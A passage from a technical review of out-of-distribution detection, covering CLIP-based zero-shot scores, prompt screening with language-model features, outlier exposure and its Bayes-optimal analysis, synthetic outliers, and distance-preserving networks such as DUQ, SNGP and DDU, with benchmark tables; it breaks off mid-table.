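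In 2021, Fort and colleagues tested CLIP as an out-of-distribution detector by giving it class names. When the list includes outside names as well as known ones, their score is the total probability of the known names. With only the CIFAR-100 names, AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 0.695. Adding the CIFAR-10 names raised it to 0.947, without training on images from either dataset. Against house numbers, adding the word "number" raised AUROC from 0.931 to 0.997. But adding phrases such as "the opposite of" followed by each known name lowered AUROC against CIFAR-10 to 0.614.

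In practice, nobody can list every class that might turn up. CLIPN's captions about what is absent and NegLabel's negative words are two ways around this. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes NegLabel as searching a large collection of text for words whose features are unlike those of the known names. These negative words are a guess at the unknown classes. An unknown class that resembles a known one, such as a new species of bird, may be closer to the known name than to any of the negative words.

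Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add more detail about the known classes instead. A language model lists a few visible parts for each class, such as the body, handle, rim and base of a bucket. The simpler version of the method, CoOD-F, multiplies the probability of each class $y$ by the average probability of its parts $P_y$, and takes the best class:

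$$s(x) = \max_y \; p(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{1}{|P_y|} \sum_{q \in P_y} p(q \mid x)$$

The full version, CoOD, finds each part in the image and scores it separately. It also checks whether the parts are arranged as they are in known examples. This check requires about 1% of the ID images, so CoOD is no longer purely zero-shot.

The table gives AUROC with CLIP ViT-B/16 for three tests. The first averages over four outside datasets of scenes, textures, plants and animals. The third uses CUB, a collection of bird photographs, with half of the species in each group as known classes and the rest as OOD data.

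| Score | ImageNet, four outside datasets | ImageNet, ImageNet-OOD | Unseen bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.902 | 0.783 | 0.754 |
| NegLabel | 0.942 | – | 0.763 |
| CoOD-F | 0.954 | 0.818 | 0.921 |
| CoOD | 0.962 | 0.846 | 0.952 |

MCM and NegLabel both did well when the outside images looked very different, but much worse on birds. The negative words improved the result by 0.040 on the very different images and by only 0.009 on birds, which fits the worry about new species.

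CoOD-F's lead on birds is harder to explain. CoOD-F uses the same image features as MCM and differs only in the added part names. The ImageNet parts list gives the goldfinch, robin and indigo bunting the same four parts: beak, head, wings and tail. If the parts for CUB are similarly generic, it isn't obvious how their names would help distinguish a known species from an unknown one. The result would be worth repeating with other fine-grained classes.

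Liu and colleagues also tested the arrangement of parts, using generated pictures of objects with a part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle inside. On these pictures, MCM had an AUROC of 0.545 and CoOD had 0.942. However, the full CoOD method processes only about 1.5 images per second, compared with 89 for MCM and 85 for CoOD-F.

### Unfamiliar prompts in language models

Language models need a different kind of detector, because most post-hoc scores assume a classifier with a fixed list of classes. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarise news articles that then receives a recipe. The model has no logit for "news article", so MSP has no direct equivalent for the whole prompt. *AP-OOD* instead uses the model's internal features for individual tokens (words or pieces of words) to improve detection in summarisation and translation.

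In a simpler approach, Barkley and colleagues averaged a frozen model's features over all the tokens of a text and applied their two detectors to the average. One task used CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, with requests outside the categories the assistant supports as the OOD data. The other used SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews, with sentences from other collections as the OOD data. The table gives AUROC for BERT, an older language model, and three sizes of Qwen3.

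| Frozen model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

As with images, the two detectors gave almost the same results on the largest model. Scale clearly helped on CLINC150, but on SST the older BERT with Mahalanobis distance beat every version of Qwen3. The best fine-tuned BERT system in the comparison reached 0.981 on SST and 0.821 on CLINC150. SST may be easier because its outside sentences come from different kinds of text, while in CLINC150 an unsupported request to an assistant can look much like a supported one.

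Barkley and colleagues suggest using such a detector to screen prompts before the model answers. A language model computes features for the whole prompt before it starts its answer, so a detector can reuse them to decide whether to reject the prompt or pass it to another system. ReSCOPED added about 5.4 milliseconds with Qwen3-4B on a single graphics card. It can also score a prompt as it arrives, though scores based on the first few tokens are unstable. In their example, the score for an ordinary request fell below the alarm threshold as more words arrived, while the score for an out-of-distribution request stayed above it for most of the request's length.

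In these tests, an "unfamiliar" prompt is one outside the assistant's task. Qwen3's pretraining data probably included many texts like CLINC150's out-of-scope requests, just as an image model's training data may have included the classes labeled as unseen in ImageNet-OOD. The tests therefore don't show whether a language model's features can be used to detect prompts unlike anything in its pretraining data. That would be much harder to test, because one would first have to establish what the pretraining data lack. Qwen3-4B is also small by 2026 standards.

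Other researchers use the same internal features for a different task, predicting whether an answer will be wrong. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong baseline from information in the model's output. Adding internal features raised its AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained small error detectors on the features of frozen Qwen3 models. The detectors worked well on questions like those in their training data but did not transfer reliably to substantially different datasets, so an error detector may also need a separate check for unfamiliar prompts.

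## Training with examples of outside inputs

A developer who has pictures of things other than cats and dogs can add them to the training data, which can train the classifier to respond to features it would otherwise ignore. In the earlier two-feature example, adding an airplane at $(1,4)$ can give the weight $w_2$ the gradient it lacked. But the airplane has no correct label among the known classes, so the developer has to choose what the classifier should output for it.

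### Three losses

In 2018, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich proposed outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain about the outside examples. For $K$ known classes, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{ID}}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(k \mid x')\right]$$

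The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy, which rewards a high probability for the correct class. The second term rewards an even split between the classes on outliers, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With two classes, the second term is 0.69 for a 50–50 split and 1.52 for a 95–5 split. After training, the detection score is MSP.

In the two-feature example, the second term's gradient for $w_2$ is $(p - \tfrac{1}{2})\,x_2$, where $p$ is the probability of "dog". With $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = 0$, the airplane's $p$ is 0.95 and the gradient is 1.8, so training lowers $w_2$. If $w_1$ stays at 3, the airplane's logit reaches zero at $w_2 = -0.75$, and the logits for cats and dogs don't change.

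A second method adds a background class, output $K+1$, and trains the network with ordinary cross-entropy to assign the outliers to it. The detection score is one minus the probability of this class.

The third method, from the paper that introduced the energy score, pushes the energy $E(x)$ of ID inputs below one margin, $m_{\text{in}}$, and that of outliers above a higher one, $m_{\text{out}}$. It adds this penalty, multiplied by a weight, to the cross-entropy on ID data:

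$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{ID}}\left[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{outliers}}\left[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\right]$$

With margins of −10 for ID inputs and −5 for outliers, an ID input with an energy of −8 and an outlier with an energy of −7 each add 4 to the penalty.

### What the losses estimate

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what each method would produce at the Bayes optimum, where the network minimises its loss perfectly. Their reference point is a binary discriminator, a model trained only to separate ID data from the training outliers. If there are $\lambda$ outliers per ID input, the best discriminator gives $x$ a probability of being ID equal to

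$$\pi(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda \, r(x)}$$

where $r(x)$ is the density ratio described earlier, with the training outliers as the OOD distribution.

A perfectly trained background class has probability $1 - \pi(x)$, so its detection score is exactly $\pi(x)$. For the energy method, with equal weight on ID inputs and outliers, the expected penalty at an input is $\pi (E - m_{\text{in}})^2 + (1-\pi)(m_{\text{out}} - E)^2$ for energies between the margins. It is lowest at

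$$E = \pi \, m_{\text{in}} + (1-\pi) \, m_{\text{out}}$$

The negative energy therefore rises with $\pi$ and ranks inputs in the same order as the discriminator. The energy term does not have to change the class probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit changes only the energy.

Outlier exposure ranks inputs differently. Let $q_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ given $x$ and given that $x$ is ID. At $x$, a share $\pi$ of the training examples have labels that follow $q$, and the rest have an even split as their target. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction equals the average target:

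$$p(k \mid x) = \pi \, q_k + \frac{1-\pi}{K}$$

The detection score, the largest of these probabilities, is then

$$s_{\text{OE}}(x) = \frac{1}{K} + \pi(x)\left(\max_k q_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

This is high only if the input resembles the ID data and also has a clear class. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider a third score as well, the highest probability that a background-class model gives any known class, which is $\pi \max_k q_k$. Four made-up pictures for the cat-and-dog classifier show how the rankings differ:

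| Picture | Discriminator, $\pi$ | Clearest class, $\max_k q_k$ | Background-class model, top known class | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photograph of a dog | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Blurred pet | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Fox | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Wolf | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.59 |

The discriminator ranks the blurred pet above both wild animals, while outlier exposure ranks it below both because its score also reflects uncertainty about the label.

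In an extreme case, outlier exposure makes outliers undetectable. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country, with poker chips as the training outliers. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the classifier should give every country equal probability for a photograph of that side. Outlier exposure trains it to do the same for poker chips, so the chips and the common side of the coin get identical scores, even though a discriminator could easily separate them.

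Real classification datasets contain few such inputs, and the methods perform similarly in practice. Over five combinations of ID data and training outliers, the average FPR95 on other OOD datasets was 19.5% for outlier exposure, 19.3% for a background class and 18.9% for a discriminator that shared its features with a classifier, compared with 60.8% for an ordinary classifier with MSP.

Sharing features with a discriminator can also improve the classifier's own score. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and outliers from OpenImages, a large and varied collection of photographs, a classifier trained this way had an average FPR95 of 29.3% with MSP, compared with 53.0% for ordinary training. Its class outputs were not trained to be uncertain on outliers, so the improvement must have come from the features. But with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the improvement was negligible, from 67.6% to 67.2%.

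### When the test outliers differ

The discriminator's ranking is the best possible only if the OOD inputs it receives after deployment come from the same distribution as the training outliers. In the two-feature example, training on the airplane at $(1,4)$ left $w_2$ at −0.75. The model then assigns an unfamiliar object at $(1,-4)$ a logit of 6 and a 99.8% probability of being a dog, higher than the 95% for a typical dog. Before the developer added the airplane, the object and a typical dog had the same probability.

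Uniform noise is an especially poor choice of outlier, because a perfect discriminator against it ranks inputs by in-distribution density alone. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise, it detected the noise perfectly but had an average AUROC of 0.459, slightly worse than chance, on seven other datasets.

They also trained on CIFAR-10 with three more realistic sets of outliers. The table gives AUROC for a discriminator with shared features and for outlier exposure. Ordinary classifiers with MSP reached 0.878 to 0.896 on CIFAR-100, depending on the data augmentation.

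| Training outliers | Discriminator, new images from the same source | Discriminator, CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 1.000 | 0.552 | 0.883 |
| OpenImages | 1.000 | 0.683 | 0.900 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.988 | 0.948 | 0.948 |

All three discriminators were nearly perfect on the kind of outlier they had trained on, but only the last was good at detecting CIFAR-100. Its outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures that is also the source of both CIFAR datasets. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR pictures from the outliers, but the remaining ones probably still closely resembled the CIFAR-100 test images.

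Outlier exposure performed better with the two less suitable sets because its score includes the classifier's confidence. This makes its ranking differ from the discriminator's, which is a problem in the coin example but helps when the training outliers poorly represent the outliers in the test data. Even so, OpenImages barely improved detection of CIFAR-100 images. It helped far more with images unlike CIFAR-10, cutting FPR95 on celebrity faces from 76% to under 1%.

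A test by Li and colleagues shows the same dependence for a background class. They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, with cups and skyscrapers as the background class, and tested it on the remaining classes. The network detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

In practice, people would use far more than two outlier classes, so this test is weak evidence of how often a large collection would fail. Li and colleagues also measured closeness by using a language model to compare class names, which could confuse the animal mouse in CIFAR-100 with a computer mouse. But larger collections have a similar problem. In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, with pictures from 597 Tiny ImageNet classes as the outliers. AUROC was 0.999 on other Tiny ImageNet classes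 but only 0.767 on CIFAR-10. The benchmark's near-OOD result is the average of the two. It rose from 0.803 with an ordinary classifier to 0.883 with outlier exposure, which hides the weak result on CIFAR-10.

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease classification, treats a background class trained on the expected kind of out-of-distribution input as a rough upper bound on what is achievable. That seems the right way to read results where the training and test outliers come from the same source.

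### The cost in accuracy

Li and colleagues also compared ordinary training with outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and the same 597 Tiny ImageNet classes as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of six datasets with new classes, but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look very different from the natural photographs in Tiny ImageNet.

It also made the classifier worse at recognising known classes in an unfamiliar style. Accuracy fell by over 10% on images with covariate shift, which came from two other collections with the same classes and from CIFAR-10 pictures altered by noise, blur, snow and other corruptions. This is a serious drawback for a user who would rather have a noisy photograph of a cat labelled correctly than flagged.

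The Bayes-optimal formula doesn't predict this loss. It multiplies every $q_k$ by the same $\pi$ and adds the same constant, so the most likely class stays the same as long as $\pi$ is above zero. But if $\pi$ is close to zero, the classes nearly tie and a small error can change the label. This could happen to a corrupted photograph of a cat that resembles the outliers more than the ID data.

Networks may also learn to recognise outliers by their style instead of their content. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that detectors trained on outliers tend to overfit the covariate shift between datasets. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that, in their experience, resizing the two sets of images by different methods was enough to make a discriminator perfect in training but useless on other datasets.

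Li and colleagues found that accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly, but other results suggest that this drop is avoidable. Wan and colleagues used the same network design and outliers and measured a drop from 95.1% to only 94.6%. Bitterwolf and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers and saw accuracy rise from 94.8% to 95.7%. Neither comparison measured accuracy under covariate shift, so they don't contradict the more worrying part of Li and colleagues' finding.

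Theory also does not always correctly predict which loss will preserve accuracy. The energy penalty should not affect classification, but fine-tuning with the penalty and OpenImages gave 73.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.2% for both ordinary training and outlier exposure.

*AOE* changes the target probabilities for outliers to preserve more of what the classifier has learned, such as that a school bus looks more like a truck than a cat. Outlier exposure's even split between classes loses this information. *AOE* divides the network's logits for an outlier by a learned temperature $T$ and uses the resulting probabilities as the target. If the logits are 4 for truck and 1 for cat, the network's probability of "truck" is 0.95. With $T = 3$, the target is 0.73, compared with 0.5 under outlier exposure. A second term in the loss pushes the target towards an even split.

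On 200 ImageNet classes, with the other 800 as outliers, accuracy was 86.4% with ordinary training, 85.8% with outlier exposure and 86.5% with *AOE*. AOE also improved detection on some datasets, raising the average far-OOD AUROC for CIFAR-100 from 0.814 to 0.860. But it didn't fix the transfer problem, since AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 stayed at 0.77.

### Broader outliers and better use of features

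One response to the transfer problem is to use a broader set of outliers. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k, using a version of the much larger ImageNet-21K as the outliers. Ordinary outlier exposure still had an average FPR95 of 61.9% on four outside datasets of plants and animals, scenes and textures. Two post-hoc scores based on features did better without any outliers, at about 49%, even though they used an earlier, less accurate version of the network.

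Their own method, RecOE, applies the outliers to the features instead of the class probabilities. It learns a small set of directions that capture most of the variation in ID features and another set for outlier features. Fine-tuning then moves each kind of input closer to its own subspace, the space spanned by those directions, and away from the other. The detection score is

$$s(x) = d_{\text{out}}(x)^2 - d_{\text{in}}(x)^2$$

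where $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the distances from the input's features to the two subspaces. The score is high if ID directions describe the input better than outlier directions do.

RecOE lowered FPR95 to 36.3%. When the network was frozen and only the directions could change, FPR95 was 46.8%, little better than with the post-hoc scores. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from changing the features. Applying the post-hoc scores to the fine-tuned network would be a useful further test, since Shen and colleagues ran them only on the earlier version.

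RecOE's advantage over ordinary outlier exposure also depended on the outliers. When Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers, RecOE had a better FPR95 (63.6% against 69.2%) but a worse AUROC (0.808 against 0.858).

### Synthetic outliers

Broad outlier sets aren't always available. *AP-OOD* cites translation from less widely spoken languages and recordings of faulty machines, which are scarce because faults are rare. Some methods therefore make their own outliers. VOS fits a Gaussian to each class's features and samples from regions where ID features are unlikely, while NPOS does something similar without assuming that the features follow a particular distribution. *BootOOD* (2025) also builds artificial outliers from ID features, partly because real outlier sets may not match the fine distinctions of the task.

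Wan and colleagues compared several of these approaches on 200 ImageNet classes. Their near-OOD figures are averages over SSB-hard and NINCO, and their far-OOD figures are averages over iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

| Method | Outliers | Near OOD, AUROC | Far OOD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with MSP | None | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| Outlier exposure | 800 other ImageNet classes | 0.845 | 0.882 |
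| *AOE* | 800 other ImageNet classes | 0.856 | 0.892 |
| VOS | Synthetic | 0.825 | 0.910 |
| NPOS | Synthetic | 0.794 | 0.945 |

Real outliers improved near-OOD detection slightly and made far-OOD detection worse, while synthetic ones did the reverse. VOS and NPOS also train a separate binary classifier for detection, so the differences may not come from the outliers alone. The pattern is still plausible, because training on synthetic outliers sampled far from the ID features can teach a detector to reject unusual features, but it doesn't show the network what an unseen class looks like. If the network gives dogs the same features as cats, real dogs won't fall in the regions that VOS samples.

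MixOE blends in-distribution images with real outliers to fill the space between them. It did worse than plain outlier exposure on ImageNet in separate comparisons by Wan et al. and Shen et al.

### Unlabelled data from deployment

Another option is to collect unlabelled inputs after deployment. These are a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but nobody has to sort them. If a share $\alpha$ is OOD, the density of the mixture divided by the ID density is

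$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,p(x \mid \text{ID}) + \alpha\,p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} = 1 - \alpha + \alpha \, r(x)$$

This rises with $r(x)$, so a perfect discriminator between the original ID data and the mixture ranks inputs in the best possible order for detecting the OOD inputs that actually occur.

The signal is weak when OOD inputs are rare. With $\alpha = 0.01$, an input that is 50 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the ID distribution has a ratio of only 1.49, compared with 0.99 for an input that is almost certainly ID. The detector needs a lot of data to estimate such small differences reliably. It also can't learn from OOD inputs until they arrive, so it can't be relied on to catch the first of a new kind. If the familiar inputs have changed too, for instance because a hospital has bought a new scanner, the discriminator will learn to flag the scanner's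 images along with any new diseases.

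## Keeping input distances in the features

Training on outside examples requires some idea of what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. Another approach is to constrain the network so that inputs that differ also get different features, whatever the difference is. The failure it aims to prevent is feature collapse, in which a network maps OOD inputs to the same features as ID inputs. The term comes from van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. (Neural collapse, described earlier, is a different phenomenon that concerns only ID data.)

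The usual illustration is two moons, a toy dataset in which two classes of points in a plane form interlocking crescents. A good detector should be confident on the crescents and nowhere else. When van Amersfoort and colleagues trained an ensemble of ordinary networks on this dataset, all its members separated the classes with nearly the same diagonal line. The ensemble was uncertain along that line and confident everywhere else, including far from both crescents.

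In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) plotted the features of an ordinary network on the same task and found OOD points close to the training points.

### The bi-Lipschitz condition

To prevent collapse, one can require that the distance between two inputs' features stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs themselves:

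$$K_L \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le K_U \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

where $K_L$ and $K_U$ are positive constants. A network that satisfies this for every pair of inputs is bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound prevents collapse, since two different inputs can't have the same features. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in the input from causing a large change in the features, which would make the classifier fragile. The upper bound alone is not enough, because a network that gives every input the same features satisfies it.

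Suppose $K_L = 0.5$ and $K_U = 2$. In the earlier two-feature example, the dog at $(1,0)$ and the airplane at $(1,4)$ are 4 apart, so their features must be between 2 and 8 apart. A network that keeps only $x_1$ puts their features 0 apart, which violates the lower bound. A network that multiplies $x_2$ by 10 puts them 40 apart, which violates the upper bound.

Now suppose that every new cat or dog is within 0.5 of some training example, while the airplane is at least 4 from all of them. The features of each new cat or dog are then within 1 of some training example's features, while the airplane's features are at least 2 from those of every training example. Any distance threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the airplane from the new cats and dogs.

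The condition guarantees detection only if OOD inputs are more than $K_U/K_L$ times (here, four times) as far from the training data as new ID inputs are. So it can only carry over to the features a gap that already exists between ID and OOD inputs.

### DUQ, SNGP and DDU

Three methods try to achieve this in a single network, without the cost of an ensemble.

**DUQ** (deterministic uncertainty quantification), the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, learns a central point $e_c$ for each class and replaces the softmax with a measure of closeness:

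$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c h(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $W_c$ is a learned weight matrix for the class, $n$ is the number of entries in $e_c$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly closeness fades with distance. The detection score is the largest $K_c$. Unlike softmax probabilities, these values can all be near zero, so the network can reject every class. To keep the features sensitive to the input, DUQ adds a gradient penalty to the loss:

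$$\lambda \left( \Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x) \Big\rVert^2 - 1 \right)^2$$

The two-sided penalty applies when the total closeness changes too slowly with the input, as well as when it changes too quickly. On the two moons dataset, penalising only fast changes left patches outside the crescents where the model was wrongly confident, while the two-sided penalty gave nearly ideal results.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of this success speculative. The penalty controls the slope of a single number, so it has no effect on directions in which that number already does not change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the features could still collapse in 3,071 directions.

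**SNGP** (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), from Liu and colleagues, constrains the weights instead. A weight matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector, and spectral normalisation keeps this factor below a chosen limit. That gives only an upper bound. The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. A residual block computes $f(x) = x + g(x)$, and if $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $L < 1$, then

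$$(1-L)\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \le (1+L)\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

because $g$ can cancel at most a share $L$ of the difference between two inputs. With $L = 0.5$, two inputs 4 apart end up between 2 and 6 apart.

SNGP also replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, whose predictions become uncertain far from the training features. Liu and colleagues found that both changes were necessary on the two moons dataset. A network with spectral normalisation but an ordinary last layer was still overconfident far from the data, and so was a Gaussian process on collapsed features.

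**DDU** (deep deterministic uncertainty), from Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps the spectral normalisation and residual connections but trains an ordinary softmax classifier. After training, it fits a Gaussian with its own mean and covariance to each class's features. An input's detection score is the density of its features under the resulting mixture.

### Early results

In the original tests, DUQ did better than an ordinary softmax network, but the penalty's contribution varied by dataset. With Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) as the ID data and handwritten digits as the OOD data, AUROC was 0.843 for the softmax network, 0.948 for DUQ without the penalty and 0.955 with it, so nearly all of the improvement came from the rest of the method. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN's house numbers as the OOD data, DUQ beat the softmax network only with the penalty. The softmax network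 reached 0.906, DUQ without the penalty 0.861 and DUQ with it 0.927. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%, and each training pass through the data took almost four times as long.

Mukhoti and colleagues later compared all three methods on a larger network trained on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give AUROC.

| Method | Accuracy | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 96.0% | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.944 |
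| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.937 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.940 |
| DDU | 96.0% | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.979 |

DDU was the best of the four on every dataset and roughly matched an ensemble of five networks. DUQ did worse than the ordinary network throughout. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, DUQ failed to converge, and SNGP detected Tiny ImageNet less well (0.789) than the ordinary network (0.815) and DDU (0.831).

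In their ImageNet experiments, Mukhoti and colleagues used ImageNet-O, a difficult set of unseen classes, as the OOD data. DDU raised AUROC from 0.507 to 0.594 with a ResNet-50, which is still poor. The same density score reached only 0.517 with VGG-16, an older design without residual connections, and no spectral normalisation. They take this as support for the bi-Lipschitz condition. However, VGG-16 differs from a ResNet in many ways, and the comparison removes the residual connections and the normalisation together, so it can't show which of them matters.

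### Pixel distance and meaning

Even a perfectly bi-Lipschitz network would preserve only the distances between its inputs, and for images those are distances between pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening every value of a CIFAR-sized photograph of an animal by 0.1 moves it a distance of 5.5 but leaves the animal the same. Changing a five-by-five patch by 0.5 in every colour channel moves the photograph only 4.3, but the patch might cover the animal's muzzle, and the photograph may no longer show the same animal.

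Liu and colleagues argue that a model must account for an input's distance from the training data to give the best possible uncertainty in the worst case, but they acknowledge that this assumes a distance that reflects real differences. For sentences, their example is similarity in meaning rather than the number of words that differ. Spectral normalisation doesn't supply such a distance, because it only limits how much the network can stretch the numbers it receives.

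Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) add in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty* that most samples in high-dimensional spaces are almost equally far from one another, so distance is a poor guide to similarity. They drop the constraint and learn reference points in feature space instead. If a photograph of an unseen animal is no further in pixels from the training photographs than a new photograph of a known animal is, the ratio in the earlier calculation is about 1, and the bi-Lipschitz condition doesn't guarantee that the unseen animal will be further away in feature space. This will often happen in near-OOD detection, while noise or a very different kind of image is more likely to be far enough away in pixels to meet the requirement.

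The constraint can also interfere with classification. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe a task with two features in which only the first determines the label, and ask whether a model should flag an input whose second feature is 1,000 when it is normally close to 0. It should if the features are medical measurements, but it should ignore the change if the second feature is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet. The training data are the same in both cases, so preserving distance amounts to assuming that every large change matters.

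### Why the guarantee fails for working networks

The bi-Lipschitz guarantee doesn't hold for the networks people use. Smith, Huang and colleagues, who include three of DUQ's four creators, identify two reasons in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021).

Image classifiers map their inputs to fewer dimensions, and no function that does this can be bi-Lipschitz. For example, a linear map from 3,072 pixel values to 512 features must send at least 2,560 independent directions to zero, so two images that differ only along those directions get identical features. Smith and colleagues prove that nonlinear networks have the same problem.

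The other reason is that the lower bound for a residual block holds only when $L$ is below 1, while published methods typically cap $L$ at a value between 3 and 6 because this works better. Even at $L = 1$, the block could learn $g(x) = -x$, which makes its output zero for every input.

Keeping $L$ below 1 would not help much in a deep network, because the bounds multiply across blocks. After ten blocks with $L = 0.5$, the lower bound is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, and the upper bound is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. For the guarantee to apply, OOD inputs would have to be about 59,000 times as far from the training data as new ID inputs. (The appendix by Smith and colleagues gives a more favourable lower bound of $1/(1+L)$ per block, but the function $g(x) = -Lx$ violates it.) The bounds describe worst cases, and trained networks may preserve distances far better.

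Smith and colleagues offer another explanation for the good results, based on spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry an image's broad shapes and areas of colour, and high frequencies carry fine detail. When a network shrinks an image by keeping every second pixel, it loses the finest detail but can keep the broad pattern. They prove that residual blocks preserve low-frequency differences between images if $L$ is below 1 and the low-frequency differences dominate at each stage.

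They then checked pairs of Fashion-MNIST images in trained networks. Low frequencies dominated in 86% of cases at the input but in only 18% to 54% deeper in the network, so the proof's assumption often failed. Its conclusion held up much better, as each block's $g$ usually shrank low-frequency differences, which prevents it from cancelling them. It did so in every case with $L$ below 1, in at least 92% of cases in each block with a limit of 6, and in at least 86% with no spectral normalisation.

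The last figure suggests that residual networks keep most broad differences without being forced to. But these pairs came from the training distribution, and collapse matters for unfamiliar inputs. Smith and colleagues searched for collapse directly and found it. Starting from a real image, they changed the pixels in many small steps while keeping the features nearly constant, and reached very different images. Filtering out fine detail between blocks stopped the search from finding low-frequency examples, but greatly reduced accuracy. If their account is right, these networks should be better at detecting unfamiliar shapes and colours than classes that differ only in fine detail.

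### What prevents collapse in practice

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, compared networks with no constraint, with residual connections alone, and with residual connections plus a Lipschitz limit. They did this for two related methods, one with a Gaussian process on the features and one with a learned density. Combining residual connections with a Lipschitz limit reduced collapse, but most of the reduction came from the residual connections. The combination improved detection on simple tasks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or Camelyon, a set of tissue images.

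They also trained the network to reconstruct its input, but detection didn't improve, and in toy examples some features that didn't help with classification still collapsed completely. Reconstruction did help networks trained on ordinary MNIST digits to classify coloured ones, but it brought no similar gain on CIFAR-100. Garrepalli, by contrast, used an oracle and found much more useful information in networks trained to reconstruct images. The two results are compatible, because reconstruction can increase the total information in the features without ensuring that any particular feature survives.

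The full constraint against collapse also made networks trained on ordinary MNIST digits less accurate on coloured ones. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that when a network is forced to record colour, the colour can interfere with recognising the digit. The same conflict appeared with Izmailov and colleagues' foggy digits, where the networks that had learned to ignore the dead pixels were the most accurate.

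### With pretrained models

In the same study, pretraining made a larger difference than the constraint. With the Gaussian-process method and a ResNet-50, pretraining on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-100 raised the average detection result from 82 to 90 out of 100. Most of the OOD data, such as house numbers and faces, were far from CIFAR-100. Replacing the ResNet-50 with newer designs, EfficientNetV2 and the Swin transformer, improved accuracy but changed detection by only about a point in either direction.

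The most recent comparison, the November 2026 benchmark in *probly*, uses a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and a fine-tuned ResNet-50 that was pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives AUROC.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
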